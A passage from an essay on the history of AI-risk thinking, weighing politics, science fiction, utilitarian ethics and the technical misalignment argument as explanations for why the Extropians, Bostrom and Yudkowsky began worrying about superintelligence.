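Libertarian politics explains the early groups' choice of remedy better than their fear of AI. According to *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?*, the Extropians regarded the Food and Drug Administration, which licenses American medicines, as their "greatest enemy" and complained of its "safety fascism". In 2000 the Singularity Institute offered a private team with a careful design, which people from that background would naturally prefer to a government inspector. But the same politics led More to defend the freedom to innovate, so it can't explain the decision to put the danger first. Nor can it explain why Bostrom feared AI, since he disliked the Extropians' politics.

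Bell and Taillandier suggest a related explanation in noting that both socialist and liberal transhumanists trusted a scientific or economic elite to choose humanity's path. Yudkowsky's plan for a few gifted programmers to settle the future for everyone fits this tradition closely, and the fit does not depend on his concern about his own death.

Science fiction probably determined who considered the question of superhuman machines at all. Ettinger published a story about freezing and immortality in 1948, long before his book on cryonics. Vinge wrote novels, and McClellan's cover story for The Observer listed comic books and science fiction among the Extropians' influences, along with Ayn Rand and Friedrich Hayek. A reader of such books could take a superhuman machine seriously in 1995, when many computer scientists would have been embarrassed to. But the genre included friendly robots as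 well as murderous ones, and millions of people read it without changing careers.

Utilitarian ethics explains why Bostrom ranked extinction above other evils, but not why he thought superintelligence was more likely than an asteroid to cause it. That was a judgement about technology. Utilitarianism also fits Yudkowsky's change of mind poorly, because neither his scruple about a donor nor his alarm at his own designs required adding up the welfare of future people across the galaxies.

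*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports a less flattering theory from some AI ethics researchers, who argue that elites worry about extinction because AI will probably hurt everybody else before it hurts them. A comfortable programmer has little reason to fear that an algorithm will refuse him a loan or send him to prison, so the danger left for him to fear is one that would kill everyone. This may well explain why the early groups paid so little attention to discrimination. It does less to explain why they worried about extinction, since nearly all comfortable programmers in 2000 ignored that too.

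The remaining explanation is the technical argument that a very capable machine need not share our values and may be impossible to correct. Good made part of this argument in 1965, and Bostrom presented it to the Extropians in 1998. It explains the content of the worry better than any of the alternatives, and it explains why people with different hopes have since come to share it. On its own, though, it doesn't explain why people began working on the problem when they did. Thousands of computer scientists could have followed the reasoning in 2000, when AI could do very little, but hardly any of them thought it worth a career. The few who did already expected superintelligence within their lifetimes, and many of them had hoped for it since they were teenagers, partly as a way to avoid dying.
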